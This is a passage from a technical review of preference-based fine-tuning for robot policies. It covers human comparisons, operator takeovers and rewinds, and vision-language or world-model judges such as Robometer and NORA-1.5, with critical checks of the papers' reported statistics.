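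When people compare clips by how good the decisions in them were, the usual model fitted to their answers learns the optimal advantage of each step, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the effects of treating this score as a reward. Doing so does little harm if the aim is only to rank clips, because the sum of the advantages measures what the raters judged.

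### When people can't tell the difference

Few studies directly measure how often two people choose the same winner when comparing robot clips. For a related measurement, *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) showed five people the same 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, along with a reference video. The participants chose the clip that was closer to the reference in body height and tilt, or answered "Can't decide".

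About 60% of the time, people couldn't decide between the clips in the most similar pairs. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. On a scale of how much closer one clip is to the target than the other, their choices were always correct above 0.3, and they could always decide above 0.4.

These figures measure accuracy against a known target, so they leave out differences in taste. If two raters each choose correctly with probability $q$ and their errors are independent, they agree on a share of pairs equal to

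$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Two raters who are each 80% accurate thus agree on only 68% of pairs, and two who are each 90% accurate agree on 82%. Before paying for thousands of labels, an engineer can have two people label the same 100 pairs and use the formula to estimate their accuracy. The estimate will be too high if both raters make the same mistakes, for instance because the camera hides the gripper.

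Kadokawa and colleagues also try to avoid pairs that are hard to judge. Clips from a single policy tend to look alike, especially if each new version is a small update of the last, so DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after every ten answers and compares it with older ones. A second network learns from the "Can't decide" answers to predict whether a person could choose between two policies.

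This prediction makes up 60% of the reward for the new policy, which therefore learns to behave in ways that people can tell apart from earlier policies. The prediction also helps select the older policy for each comparison, but it has almost no effect on that choice under the settings printed in the paper. The selection weight is $e^{0.001 D}$, where $D$ is a probability, so the weights of any two policies differ by at most 0.1%. Most of the benefit probably comes from training policies that behave differently.

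DAPPER's main training experiments used a simulated rater that gave no answer when two clips were too similar. DAPPER needed hundreds of comparisons, about a tenth as many as earlier methods. When clips had to differ by at least 0.4 to get an answer, removing the reward for distinguishable behaviour more than tripled the number of comparisons needed.

A person took about seven seconds per answer, or just over a minute for ten, while training the next policy took 12 to 13 minutes in simulation. Retraining a VLA from scratch after every ten answers would be impractical, but an engineer can compare rollouts from different checkpoints and use the "Can't decide" answers to train a small filter for future pairs.

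The filter shouldn't remove every close pair. Kadokawa and colleagues found that favouring easy comparisons too strongly made the sample less diverse and learning less efficient. Close pairs also become more important as the policy improves. Once the robot always holds the bag by its edge, two rollouts may differ only by a few millimetres of grip or a slightly faster lift, and a rater may need a close-up or slow motion to see the difference.

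## Turning human corrections into pairs

When an operator takes over from the robot, the correction can serve as the winner of a preference pair and the policy's own actions as the loser. The correction can show the policy behaviour that is missing from its own attempts. If the USB plug misses the socket in both clips, a rater can only pick the better failure, which doesn't teach the policy how to insert the plug, but an operator can take over and insert it. The label comes from the decision to intervene, so nobody has to compare clips afterwards, though a skilled operator has to watch every rollout.

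### The matched-state problem

DPO needs a winner and a loser from the same starting state, and a human takeover alone doesn't provide such a pair. The policy's mistake might begin with the plug 3 cm from the socket, but the person takes over a second later, when the plug is jammed against the rim. To record the right behaviour from the earlier state, someone would have to put the robot and every object back where they were.

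Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) name this as one of two obstacles to applying preference methods from language models to robots in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, an early version of the KTO paper mentioned above. An engineer can send a language model the same prompt twice, but a robot's actions change the scene. Xia and colleagues call paired rollouts under the same conditions infeasible in the real world. That seems too strong for whole rollouts, because a person can put a cup back on its mark before each attempt. Restoring the middle of a task is much harder, for instance when a pen is half out of its holder and its cap is slipping from the gripper.

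### Labels without pairs

HAPO, a method from Xia and colleagues, labels each action separately instead of using preference pairs. An operator watches the policy work and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for moving the arm. The program then marks the 10 actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions as desirable.

With $h$ as in DPO, but for a single action, training maximises

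$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(h - z_0) & \text{for a desirable action} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z_0 - h) & \text{for an undesirable action} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. It replaces the missing half of the pair, so a desirable action has to gain probability relative to this overall drift instead of relative to a specific rejected action. The paper's loss formula correctly minimises $-v$, but its pseudocode maximises $-v$, which would train the policy to repeat its mistakes.

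The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ address the second obstacle, which is that OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens. A token next to the right one produces nearly the right movement, but a token-based loss doesn't take that closeness into account. Xia and colleagues therefore decode the policy's prediction into a movement, measure its distance from the recorded one, and let $w$ be that action's share of the total distance in the batch:

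$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

For example, in a batch of eight with both $\beta$ values set to 8, a desirable action with average error gets a weight of 0.63, and one with three times that error gets 0.95. Undesirable actions with the same errors get 0.37 and 0.05. Their weight falls as error grows because a policy that already moves differently from the recorded mistake has less to unlearn.

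Each batch contains 50% expert actions, 25% corrections and 25% failure actions. Without this balance, batches would contain very few failure actions. For example, 300 demonstrations of 200 steps each contain 60,000 actions, while 50 rollouts with two takeovers each yield only 1,000 marked failure actions in total, or ten per takeover.

Xia and colleagues tested HAPO on four tasks in RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark. They trained OpenVLA on 300 demonstrations, then collected 50 rollouts with interventions per task.

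| Task | Base policy | DAgger | Sirius (weighted imitation) | DPO | TPO | KTO | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 44% | 42% | 34% | 52% | 54% | 48% | 60% |
| Stack three blocks | 46% | 50% | 52% | 46% | 54% | 52% | 54% |
| Three-piece assembly | 44% | 36% | 34% | 28% | 40% | 46% | 46% |
| Square | 28% | 28% | 38% | 22% | 18% | 32% | 32% |
| Average | 40.5% | 39.0% | 39.5% | 37.0% | 41.5% | 44.5% | 48.0% |

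The paper reports an average of 43.5% for KTO, but KTO's four rates average 44.5%. Nearly all of HAPO's lead over KTO comes from the coffee task. The paper describes 50 trials under three seeds, but every rate is an even percentage, which suggests 50 attempts per task in total. In that case, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 5 points, and HAPO's 7.5-point lead over the base policy is only suggestive.

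The table also provides little evidence on whether real matched pairs would work better than single labels. For the DPO baseline, Xia and colleagues made the losers by adding random noise to the base policy's predictions, rather than using mistakes the robot had made. For TPO, they chose positive and negative samples by the timing of the takeover, without restoring a common start.

HAPO kept old skills better than DAgger did. The researchers changed the position, background or texture in three of the scenes and trained on 20 rollouts from the changed scene and 20 original demonstrations. With HAPO, average success rose from 21.3% to 28.0% in the changed scenes and from 39.3% to 45.3% in the original scenes. After DAgger, it was 22.7% in the changed scenes and 30.7% in the original scenes.

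The real-robot experiments used 100 demonstrations and 20 rollouts with interventions per task. The main task was to fit a square part onto a stick, with 20 attempts in each condition.

| Method | Square, familiar scene | Stick moved | New tablecloth | New stick colour | Hang | Put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 65% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 70% | 85% |
| DAgger | 65% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 65% | 85% |
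| TPO | 75% | 40% | 20% | 45% | 75% | 80% |
| HAPO | 85% | 55% | 30% | 55% | 90% | 100% |

HAPO succeeded in 45 of 80 attempts across the four conditions of the square task, compared with 36 for TPO and 25 for the base policy. Its lead over the base policy is more than three standard errors, but its lead over TPO could be due to chance. HAPO also raised the success rate of π0-FAST, another token-based policy, from 85% to 95% on the real square task.

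### Rewinding the robot

Wu and colleagues keep the pairs and restore the scene. Their operator wears a virtual-reality headset and proceeds in three steps:

1. When the policy makes an error, the operator triggers a rewind and chooses how far back the robot goes, ideally to just before the error began. The program saves the rewound segment as the loser.
2. The headset shows the camera image from that earlier moment, and the operator puts the objects back to match it.
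3. The operator steers the robot through the correct behaviour, which becomes the winner.

The accuracy of the match is limited by what the operator can see, which matters for a USB plug that needs sub-millimetre accuracy. Resetting was also the part of the system operators liked least. They agreed that it was quick and easy in about 56% of responses, compared with roughly 80% or more agreement on the other four questions.

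The two recordings share a state only at the start. Soon after, the camera images on one path have no counterpart on the other. Wu and colleagues fill this gap by computing what the operator might have done from the states on the failed path.

Suppose the plug is 4 mm to the left of the operator's path. The program looks for the most similar moment in the correction, using the distance

$$d = \lVert \Delta p \rVert + 0.5\,\theta + 0.2\,\lvert \Delta g \rvert$$

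where $\Delta p$ is the difference in gripper position, $\theta$ the angle between the two orientations and $\Delta g$ the difference in gripper opening, from 0 to 1. If positions are in metres, an angle of 10° counts as much as about 9 cm, and an open gripper against a closed one as much as 20 cm. The program is therefore unlikely to match a gripper that holds the plug with an empty one.

From the matched moment, the program takes the next 50 steps of the correction, which last one second. It replaces the first 35 with a smooth curve from the robot's actual position to the correction's position at step 35, and keeps the last 15 unchanged. This synthetic chunk is the winner, and the next 50 steps of the failed path are the loser. On the operator's path, the program uses the same chunk as both winner and loser, so the contrast cancels and only imitation and the penalty for deviating from the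 reference policy remain.

The synthetic winners are never executed, but Wu and colleagues argue that the curves are safe because they cover only a few millimetres to a centimetre. Each curve lasts 0.7 seconds, so it stays that short only if the gripper moves slower than about 1.4 cm per second, which is plausible near a socket but not while the arm is reaching across the table.

The curve also does not account for the objects. If the policy pushed a bottle aside before the operator stopped it, the image shows the bottle in its new place, but the synthetic winner leads to where the bottle stood after the reset. To limit such cases, the program never starts a curve in the last second of the failed segment, where most collisions occur. As a result, a rewind of less than a second yields no contrast. Wu and colleagues observed no failures they could attribute to the curves.

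### Results from rewound pairs

For FlowPRO, Wu and colleagues collected 90 to 161 pairs per task over three rounds, on top of the 298 to 773 demonstrations used for the initial SFT. They tested the method on a two-armed robot with π0 and π0.5 as base policies. Each cell gives the success rate with π0 first, then with π0.5.

| Method | Pack cosmetics | Cap a pen | Insert USB plug | Pack pencil case | Average |
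|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 88 / 86% | 83 / 86% | 80 / 82% | 83 / 85% | 84.1% |
| DAgger-Buffered | 90 / 93% | 89 / 92% | 85 / 89% | 89 / 87% | 89.3% |
| TPO | 92 / 95% | 94 / 93% | 87 / 91% | 88 / 90% | 91.3% |
| π0.6* | 94 / 92% | 91 / 94% | 90 / 93% | 90 / 88% | 91.5% |
| FlowPRO | 99 / 99% | 98 / 99% | 92 / 95% | 93 / 93% | 96.0% |

DAgger-Buffered imitates the same corrections as DAgger but samples new ones far more often during training. That change alone added 5.1 of the 11.9 points that separate DAgger from FlowPRO, and any imitation method could use it. The π0.6* baseline learns from actions labeled as winners or losers, and engineers set the label to "winner" when the robot runs. This baseline is a reduced version of the original method, which also learns to estimate how good an action is.

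FlowPRO was also the fastest in every column. With π0.5, it packed the pencil case in 38 seconds on average, compared with 57 for DAgger.

For the TPO baseline, Wu and colleagues summed their own regularised loss over whole rollouts instead of using the original DPO loss. The comparison therefore keeps the type of loss fixed and mainly changes the unit from a rollout to a chunk. Failures fell from 8.8% with rollouts to 4.0% with chunks. The TPO baseline also skipped some states and had no synthetic winners, so the result supports using chunks and synthetic winners together but doesn't show how much each contributed.

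The results table reports 100 rollouts for each of three training runs, but the statistical analysis uses 100 per cell. With only 100 rollouts per cell, FlowPRO's lead over TPO on any one task could be due to chance, but FlowPRO leads in all eight comparisons. When the comparisons are pooled, FlowPRO's odds of success are 2.3 times those of TPO, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.6.

*Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), a report from Tencent, applies the same data collection and loss to the company's own base model. After three rounds, success reached 99% for inserting bottles, 99% for capping a pen and 98% for the USB plug, compared with 93%, 88% and 86% with DAgger. The recipe therefore works outside the π0 family. But the report comes from the same laboratory as FlowPRO and uses the same robot platform, so it is not an independent replication. It also has no TPO baseline, so it can't settle the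 question of the unit.

### A loser that the robot never executes

*PreferenceFlow* pairs two action sequences that start from the same observation, without resetting the scene. The system records camera images while an operator steers the robot. A program later feeds a recorded observation to the policy and labels the first 10 steps of the policy's output as worse than the operator's next 10. At 30 steps per second, each sequence covers a third of a second.

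The method produces many pairs because a new one starts at every step. Takeovers last about 2 to 5 seconds in total per episode. If each episode had a single takeover, the 50 episodes per task would yield roughly 2,500 to 7,000 pairs, although neighbouring pairs share most of their actions.

Unlike FlowPRO, *PreferenceFlow* pairs a winner that was executed on the robot with a loser that the policy only proposed. Some of these proposals might have worked, especially late in a takeover, when the operator has already lined up the plug. Longer windows also make the comparison less fair, because the operator keeps reacting to new images while the policy chooses its whole chunk of actions from the first one.

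Steering the frozen policy with a scoring model trained on these pairs raised average success from 69.0% to 90.5% across four insertion tasks, with 50 attempts per task. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the takeovers reached 84.5%, which is 1.8 standard errors lower. A scoring model trained on the success or failure of whole rollouts reached 76.0%. With only 10 episodes of interventions per task, *PreferenceFlow* reached 78.5%.

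The pairs weren't enough by themselves, so training also penalised steep changes in the score and any push away from actions in the demonstrations. Without either penalty, the robot was unstable at the normal steering strength. At a weaker, stable setting, it succeeded in 69.0% of attempts, the same rate as the unsteered policy.

Imitating the corrections helped much more here than in the RoboMimic experiment, where DAgger didn't improve on the base policy. Xia and colleagues attribute their result to the difference between demonstrations and intervention data. Another likely reason is that the baselines imitated different data. The baseline in *PreferenceFlow* copied only the operator's actions, while Xia and colleagues describe mixing in the interaction rollouts, which also contain the policy's mistakes.

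### Was the takeover necessary?

All three methods assume the operator is right to intervene, but a nervous operator may stop a movement that would have succeeded. If 20% of takeovers are unnecessary, a fifth of the actions HAPO labels as failures are fine, and 5% of each batch trains the policy to avoid good behaviour. In FlowPRO, the winner would still be a good demonstration, but the policy would learn to avoid an equally good path.

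None of the experiments measures how often this happens. *PreferenceFlow* comes closest, with a control that reverses the labels of randomly chosen pairs. Success dropped to 63.5%, 27 points below the result with correct labels. This was also below the unsteered policy, though by little more than one standard error. The control shows that the direction of the labels matters, but an operator's errors are unlikely to be random. For example, an operator who always intervenes when the gripper moves fast will teach the policy to be slow.

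In a simulator, an engineer can save the state at each takeover and let the policy continue from there to see whether it fails. On a real robot, in a few dozen rollouts where nothing can break, the operator can press a button instead of taking over, then count how many of the marked rollouts still succeed.

### When did the mistake happen?

A takeover shows when the operator noticed the problem, which can be long after the policy caused it. Suppose the robot grips a cup off-centre at step 100, the cup starts to slip at step 160, and the operator takes over at step 170. HAPO marks steps 160 to 169 as undesirable, which leaves out the bad grip at step 100. Those ten steps last half a second at 20 steps per second, the rate at which Xia and colleagues recorded their real demonstrations.

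The bad grasp falls outside the window and counts as desirable. HAPO's pseudocode also gives the policy's ordinary actions the same code as expert actions, so the grasp could end up in the half of the batch meant for expert actions. A longer window would catch the grasp, but would also mark 60 steps of carrying the cup as undesirable. The right length depends on the task and the control rate, so 10 steps is a poor default to copy without checking it against video.

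In FlowPRO, the operator can rewind to before the grasp. The segment then includes some good reaching, but this does less harm than it would under TPO. Where the failed path runs close to the correction, the synthetic winner is nearly identical to the loser, so their effects on training mostly cancel. Wu and colleagues note that a person still has to decide when to rewind and how far, and they suggest using a learned failure detector to trigger the rewind.

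*PreferenceFlow* uses no actions from before the takeover, so it doesn't require identifying when the mistake happened. But its pairs come only from states the operator steered the robot through, so a policy can learn more from them about freeing a jammed plug than about avoiding the jam.

A takeover can also start in the middle of a chunk. *EXPO-FT* (2026), which uses interventions for online reinforcement learning instead of pairs, replaces the policy's actions with the operator's for the steps the operator controlled and keeps the rest of the chunk. Labelling this mixed chunk as a winner would credit the operator with some of the policy's actions. *PreferenceFlow* avoids this by using only windows that the operator controlled from start to finish.

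### Skill or style

If people produce all the winners and the policy produces all the losers, every difference between people and the policy also separates winners from losers. Operators may pause more or move one axis at a time, and a handheld controller adds tremor. A model can lower its loss by fitting these traits without learning where the plug should go. FlowPRO's synthetic winners could add another cue, since a computed curve is smoother than most real movements.

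*PreferenceFlow* offers indirect evidence. Its scoring model rates each step of a chunk separately, and success fell from 90.5% to 77.0% when the researchers used a larger model that relates the steps to one another. They suspect that the larger model learned the operator's overall style.

An engineer can check for the problem by training a small classifier to tell winners from losers using only their actions. If the classifier is nearly always right, the policy can use the same shortcut to lower the preference loss. Adding some pairs in which people steered both the winner and the loser, as in the garment-folding data of Moletta and colleagues, would weaken the cue.

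Even a skilful correction doesn't show which part of the robot's action it was meant to fix. The operator may have raised the arm, slowed it down and turned the wrist, when only the turn mattered. For this reason, HAPO exempts only the gripper part of an undesirable action from the penalty, because the gripper often should stay closed both before and after the takeover.

*OopsieRecover* (2026) also asks the operator to describe the intended behaviour in words. A vision-language model then proposes several explanations for the correction, and the method keeps those that also fit the other interventions and are neither too narrow nor too permissive. Even without such a model, whoever checks the pairs can compare them with a short note from the operator, such as "turn the wrist before lowering the plug".

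## Ranking by vision-language judges, world models and demonstrations

Comparisons and corrections take a person's time for every new label, but a model or program can supply the labels instead. A vision-language model can compare images of two rollouts, a world model can predict where a proposed action would lead, and a short program can measure how far that action is from the one a demonstrator took. None of these rankers needs a cost function written for each task, but each ranks certain kinds of bad behaviour too highly.

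### Asking a general-purpose model

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) queries a model such as Gemini or GPT-4 Vision in two steps. The model first describes two camera images and compares how well each achieves the written goal. Given this answer in a second prompt, it then outputs a label of 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no discernible difference. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the procedure to recorded robot data and leaves the −1 pairs out of training. Both methods use the labels to fit a reward model.

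An engineer can rank whole rollouts this way by comparing their final images. The result resembles a success label, but it can also rank two failures. However, a final image doesn't show what happened earlier, so a rollout in which the robot knocked over a glass and the water ran off the table may look as good as a clean one.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, sent Gemini the first, middle and last images of each segment. They considered one image too little to represent behaviour and 30 too slow to query. With three images, 10,000 comparisons took about 10 hours, or 3.6 seconds each. Nobody has to watch the segments, and each answer took about half the time people needed in the experiment by Kadokawa and colleagues.

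Their method, PLARE, trains the policy on these labels without a reward model. The loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, as in DPO, but the margin has no reference policy:

$$m = \alpha \left( \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid s^w_t) - \lambda \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid s^l_t) \right)$$

The discount $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, $\alpha$ scales the margin, and a $\lambda$ below 1 weakens the penalty on the rejected segment. The loss comes from contrastive preference learning, which assumes that raters judge by regret. This assumption allows the two segments to start in different states, and Luu and colleagues draw them at random from the dataset.

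However, they ask Gemini which segment performs the task better, which is a different question. Suppose one segment starts with the drawer almost fully open and the robot does nothing, while in the other the robot grips the handle of a closed drawer and starts to pull. The second robot made better decisions, but the first segment looks closer to the goal. If the judge chooses the first segment, the policy learns to do nothing. This problem is much smaller when both rollouts start from the same state.

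### How often Gemini was right

Luu and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against ground-truth labels for four tasks in MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark. They also trained policies on the ground-truth labels, which shows how much Gemini's errors lowered the success rate. The last three columns give success rates.

| Task | "Equal" answers | Correct labels | Imitation only | Gemini's labels | Ground-truth labels |
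|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3% | 70% | 61.5% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 11% | 69% | 49.3% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Slide a plate | 36% | 81% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Open a door | 10% | 70% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Average | 15% | 73% | 51.9% | 70.0% | 78.3% |

On the drawer task, Gemini labeled only 3% of pairs equal, and about 30% of its labels were wrong. It rarely labeled pairs equal when it should have. On the plate task, it labeled far more pairs equal and was right more often when it picked a winner. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a judge's labels are suspect if it almost never labels a pair equal.

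Leaving out the "equal" pairs raised average success from 65.7% to 68.7%. The gain on each task is within or close to the variation between training runs, but the policy improved on all four tasks, so dropping these pairs is a reasonable default.

Training on Gemini's labels achieved about two thirds of the improvement over imitation that training on ground-truth labels did. That is good for labels that are wrong more than a quarter of the time. The comparison slightly favours PLARE, though, because Luu and colleagues used the same results to choose its dropout rate (a setting that limits overfitting) separately for each task. With one rate for all tasks, PLARE's average was 68.7% instead of 70.0%.

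Label accuracy alone doesn't predict how much performance drops. The drawer and puck labels were about equally accurate, but the errors lowered performance by 2 points on the drawer task and by more than 18 on the puck task.

These policies were also small networks with about 280,000 parameters, and in simulation they received exact object positions. A VLA has far more capacity to fit wrong labels. On a real Sawyer arm, PLARE beat the other methods that Luu and colleagues tested at lifting a banana and opening a drawer, but they ran only ten trials per task.

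### Training a judge on robot videos

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a judge specifically for robot videos. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, and used more than a million recordings from 21 robot types. Robometer receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames, and predicts which video better completes the task. It also predicts progress and success for each frame of the first video.

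People didn't have to compare these videos. The training program makes pairs in three ways:

- It pairs a successful attempt with a failed one under the same instruction, or two attempts with different progress scores.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and picks one of their instructions. The video that matches the instruction wins.
- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The normal version wins.

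Both videos always have eight frames, so Robometer can't use their length as a clue to quality.

To test the judge, Liang and colleagues collected new videos at three universities and labelled each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the order of these labels. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-mini the final frames and the prompt from *RL-VLM-F*.

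| Test set | Recordings | GPT-5-mini, final frames | Robometer, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, USC | 24 | 52.1% | 75.0% |
| Two Koch arms, USC | 150 | 54.4% | 79.4% |
| Trossen robot, USC | 27 | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| xArm, USC | 36 | 48.6% | 88.9% |
| Franka arm, MIT | 304 | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| SO-101 arm, UT Dallas | 30 | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | | 55.5% | 82.5% |

Liang and colleagues describe 500 comparisons per test set, but the smaller sets can't contain that many different pairs. The USC Franka set has four tasks with two recordings at each quality level, which gives 48 pairs of unequal quality. The published rates of 52.1% and 75.0% match 25 and 36 of 48 pairs. The standard error for this set is therefore 6 to 7 points, rather than the roughly 2 points that 500 comparisons would give. The average difference of 27 points is still much too large to be chance.

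GPT-5-mini's average is barely above chance, but this may be partly due to the scoring. The prompt allows it to answer −1 instead of choosing, and Liang and colleagues don't say how they counted such answers. If it declined to choose on 20% of pairs and each counted as an error, its accuracy on the remaining pairs would be 69%, about the same as Gemini's on three of the MetaWorld tasks. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and the comparison gave it one frame and Robometer eight. The results support using Robometer over this prompt, but they don't show that specialised judges beat the best general models.

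Robometer was correct on 97.6% of pairs of videos from different tasks, and GPT-5-mini on 65.1%. Telling tasks apart helps if the policy picks up the wrong fruit, but these scores are weaker evidence of how well a model ranks ordinary preference pairs, in which both robots attempt the same task and one does it slightly better.

### Why comparisons helped

Liang and colleagues also ranked videos by the progress that Robometer predicts for the last frame. They report Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If ties count as half right, it converts into pairwise accuracy:

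$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Training on progress alone gave a $\tau$ of about 0.3, or 65% accuracy. Adding comparisons raised it to a little over 0.5, or about 76%, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64, or 82%. The earlier *RoboReward* models, which give each video a score from 1 to 5, reached about 0.5 on the same test sets.

Progress labels are easy to make for a successful demonstration, because progress can be assumed to rise steadily from 0 to 1. In a failed attempt, the robot might lift a cup, drop it and lift it again, and there is no easy way to label the progress in every frame. But a comparison only requires knowing that the failed attempt is worse than a successful one.

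Processing the two videos together also helped. When Liang and colleagues scored each video separately and trained on the difference, $\tau$ fell from 0.64 to 0.33, equivalent to a drop from 82% accuracy to 66%. An engineer who prompts a general model for labels should probably also put both rollouts in one prompt instead of scoring them separately.

Liang and colleagues used Robometer's comparisons to select recorded segments for π0.5 to imitate, which is the closest they came to making pairs for DPO. They also used its progress scores as a reward for online reinforcement learning. With 20 evaluation trials per policy, π0's success at taking a bowl from a dish rack rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when *RoboReward* supplied the reward. *RoboReward* often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

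### Where video judges go wrong

A video judge can only rank what the camera records. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can detect problems with contact force or grasp stability only once their effects are visible. It can therefore rank a robot that squeezes a ripe tomato above one that holds it gently but takes a less direct path.

Sampling frames also hides short events. Eight frames from a 20-second rollout are almost three seconds apart, so a robot can hit a box and recover between two of them. Even a much higher frame rate would miss many of the single-step force violations that Fan and colleagues found.

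Training on reversed videos may also introduce a bias against recovering from mistakes. A robot with a poor grip on a cup should put it down, retreat and try again, but the start of this recovery looks like a video played backwards, which usually means the robot is losing progress. Liang and colleagues don't test whether Robometer penalises such recoveries, so a test set should include some if the policy is meant to learn them.

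The failures in the training data are also mostly artificial. About 140,000 recordings come from datasets that contain failed attempts, and nearly three quarters of those recordings are from simulation. Some of the simulated failures are demonstrations with random noise added to each action. A policy on a real robot fails differently, for example by smoothly closing its gripper just above the object.

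Predicted progress also depends on how detailed the instruction is. For a coffee machine, it stalled or fell with a short instruction but rose through the stages with a detailed one. A prompt such as "Insert the pod, close the lid and place the cup under the spout" is therefore better for the judge than "make coffee", even if the policy will receive the short version.

### Predicting where an action leads

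Video judges need rollouts, which on a real robot take time and can break things. *NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) avoids running the robot by ranking actions that the policy has proposed but not executed. The method takes an observation from a recorded demonstration, samples several sequences of five actions from the policy, and scores each one. In each pair, the higher-scoring sequence is the winner and the other is the loser. Both start from the same observation, as DPO requires.

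One score comes from a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change if the robot takes certain actions. Hung and colleagues use V-JEPA2-AC, which has 1.3 billion parameters. It doesn't draw the future image but predicts its embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The score measures how close this prediction is to the embedding of a goal image:

$$R_{\text{goal}}(a) = -\big\lVert J(o_{\text{goal}}) - W(o_t, a) \big\rVert_1$$

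Here $J$ turns an image into its embedding, $W$ predicts the embedding after the action sequence $a$, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. The goal image can be the last image of the demonstration or the image five steps ahead, which Hung and colleagues call a subgoal.

The other score is the distance between the proposed actions and the demonstrated actions $a^*$ at that point:

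$$R_{\text{demo}}(a) = -\lVert a^* - a \rVert_1$$

Hung and colleagues combine the two because each has a different weakness. The world model learned from limited robot data and makes noisy predictions, while the demonstration is reliable but shows only one way to do the task. The text gives the demonstration score half the weight:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{goal}} + 0.5\, R_{\text{demo}}$$

Each score's influence depends on its units as well as its weight, and the two distances have different units. Suppose candidate A has a goal distance of 900 and a demonstration distance of 1, and candidate B has distances of 940 and 3. With the demonstration distance given half weight, A leads by 41 points, of which the demonstration score contributes 1. The balance could reverse if the code averages over the embedding's many entries instead of adding them up. Someone reusing the formula should divide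 each score by its typical spread between candidates before choosing a weight.

### Each score alone and combined

Hung and colleagues trained NORA-1.5 with DPO on pairs from each score and from the combinations. SimplerEnv has one test with images matched to real scenes and another with varied lighting, textures and objects. The real-robot tests used a Galaxea A1 arm and the version of NORA-1.5 that outputs tokens. All figures are average success rates.

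| Score used to rank actions | SimplerEnv, matched | SimplerEnv, varied | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 77.9% | 70.7% | 94.5% | 56.9% |
| Final image | 76.4% | 72.5% | 95.0% | not tested |
| Subgoal image | 78.7% | 72.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Demonstrated action | 81.2% | 72.5% | 94.9% | 57.7% |
| Final image and demonstrated action | 82.8% | 71.9% | 94.8% | 61.5% |
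| Subgoal image and demonstrated action | 79.0% | 73.0% | not tested | 70.0% |

No single score is best in every setting. The paper's main result for matched SimplerEnv uses the final image with the demonstrated action, its LIBERO result uses the final image alone, and its real-robot result uses the subgoal with the demonstrated action. Each result comes from the best option tested in that setting, so together they somewhat overstate what an engineer would get by choosing one score in advance.

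The two SimplerEnv tests have just over 1,000 episodes in total, and Hung and colleagues average two runs. If the tests are about equal in size, the standard error of a difference is roughly 1.8 points. The best combination's 4.9-point gain in the matched test is probably real, but its 1.6-point lead over the demonstration score alone could be chance. The differences on LIBERO are half a point or less.

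Most of the gain in the matched test comes from the task of moving one object near another, where success rose from 78.7% after SFT to 88.0% after DPO. But the pretrained policy had reached 88.6% before fine-tuning, so preference training seems to have restored an ability that SFT had damaged.

On the real robot, each policy attempted each of 13 tasks ten times. The policy trained with the subgoal and the demonstrated action succeeded in 91 of 130 attempts, compared with 74 for SFT, a difference of 2.2 standard errors. It also needed fewer action chunks to grasp the target, 7.0 on average instead of 9.7. The policy trained with the demonstration score alone succeeded 75 times, one more than SFT, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the world model. Hung and colleagues did not test the world model alone on the robot, so it is unclear whether the demonstration score helped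 at all.

### When the goal image misleads

A robot needs perhaps 100 actions to put an apple on a plate, and each candidate covers only five. The scene is almost as far from the final image after five good actions as after five mediocre ones, so a small prediction error can reverse the ranking. Hung and colleagues also suspect that the world model is less reliable for distant goals. The subgoal is only five steps away, so useful differences should be easier to detect.

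The final image also shows the arm's final position. If the demonstration ends with the apple on the plate and the arm to one side, moving an empty gripper to that side makes the scene look more like the goal. A robot can therefore score higher by leaving the apple and moving its arm to the final pose.

Neither goal image specifies what the robot should avoid on the way. Success at moving one object near another fell to 73.9% when the final image was the only goal. This task requires the robot to avoid obstacles, and Hung and colleagues suggest that a purely goal-directed score does not account for that.

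A subgoal has a different drawback, because it also depends on the demonstrator's speed. A candidate that follows the right path twice as fast will overshoot the subgoal within the five steps and lose to a slower one. If the demonstrators were cautious, these pairs will train the policy to be cautious too.

### When there is more than one right way

Hung and colleagues themselves object to ranking actions by their distance from a demonstration. Many tasks have several good solutions, but this score penalizes every departure from the recorded one. It also gives no guidance in states the demonstration doesn't cover, where the policy most needs to learn how to recover.

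The ranking can even favour an action that fails over one that works. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the apple, and the demonstrator went around it 4 cm to the left:

| Path past the bottle | Distance from the demonstration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm to the left | 1 cm | Reaches the apple |
| Straight ahead | 4 cm | Hits the bottle |
| 4 cm to the right | 8 cm | Reaches the apple |

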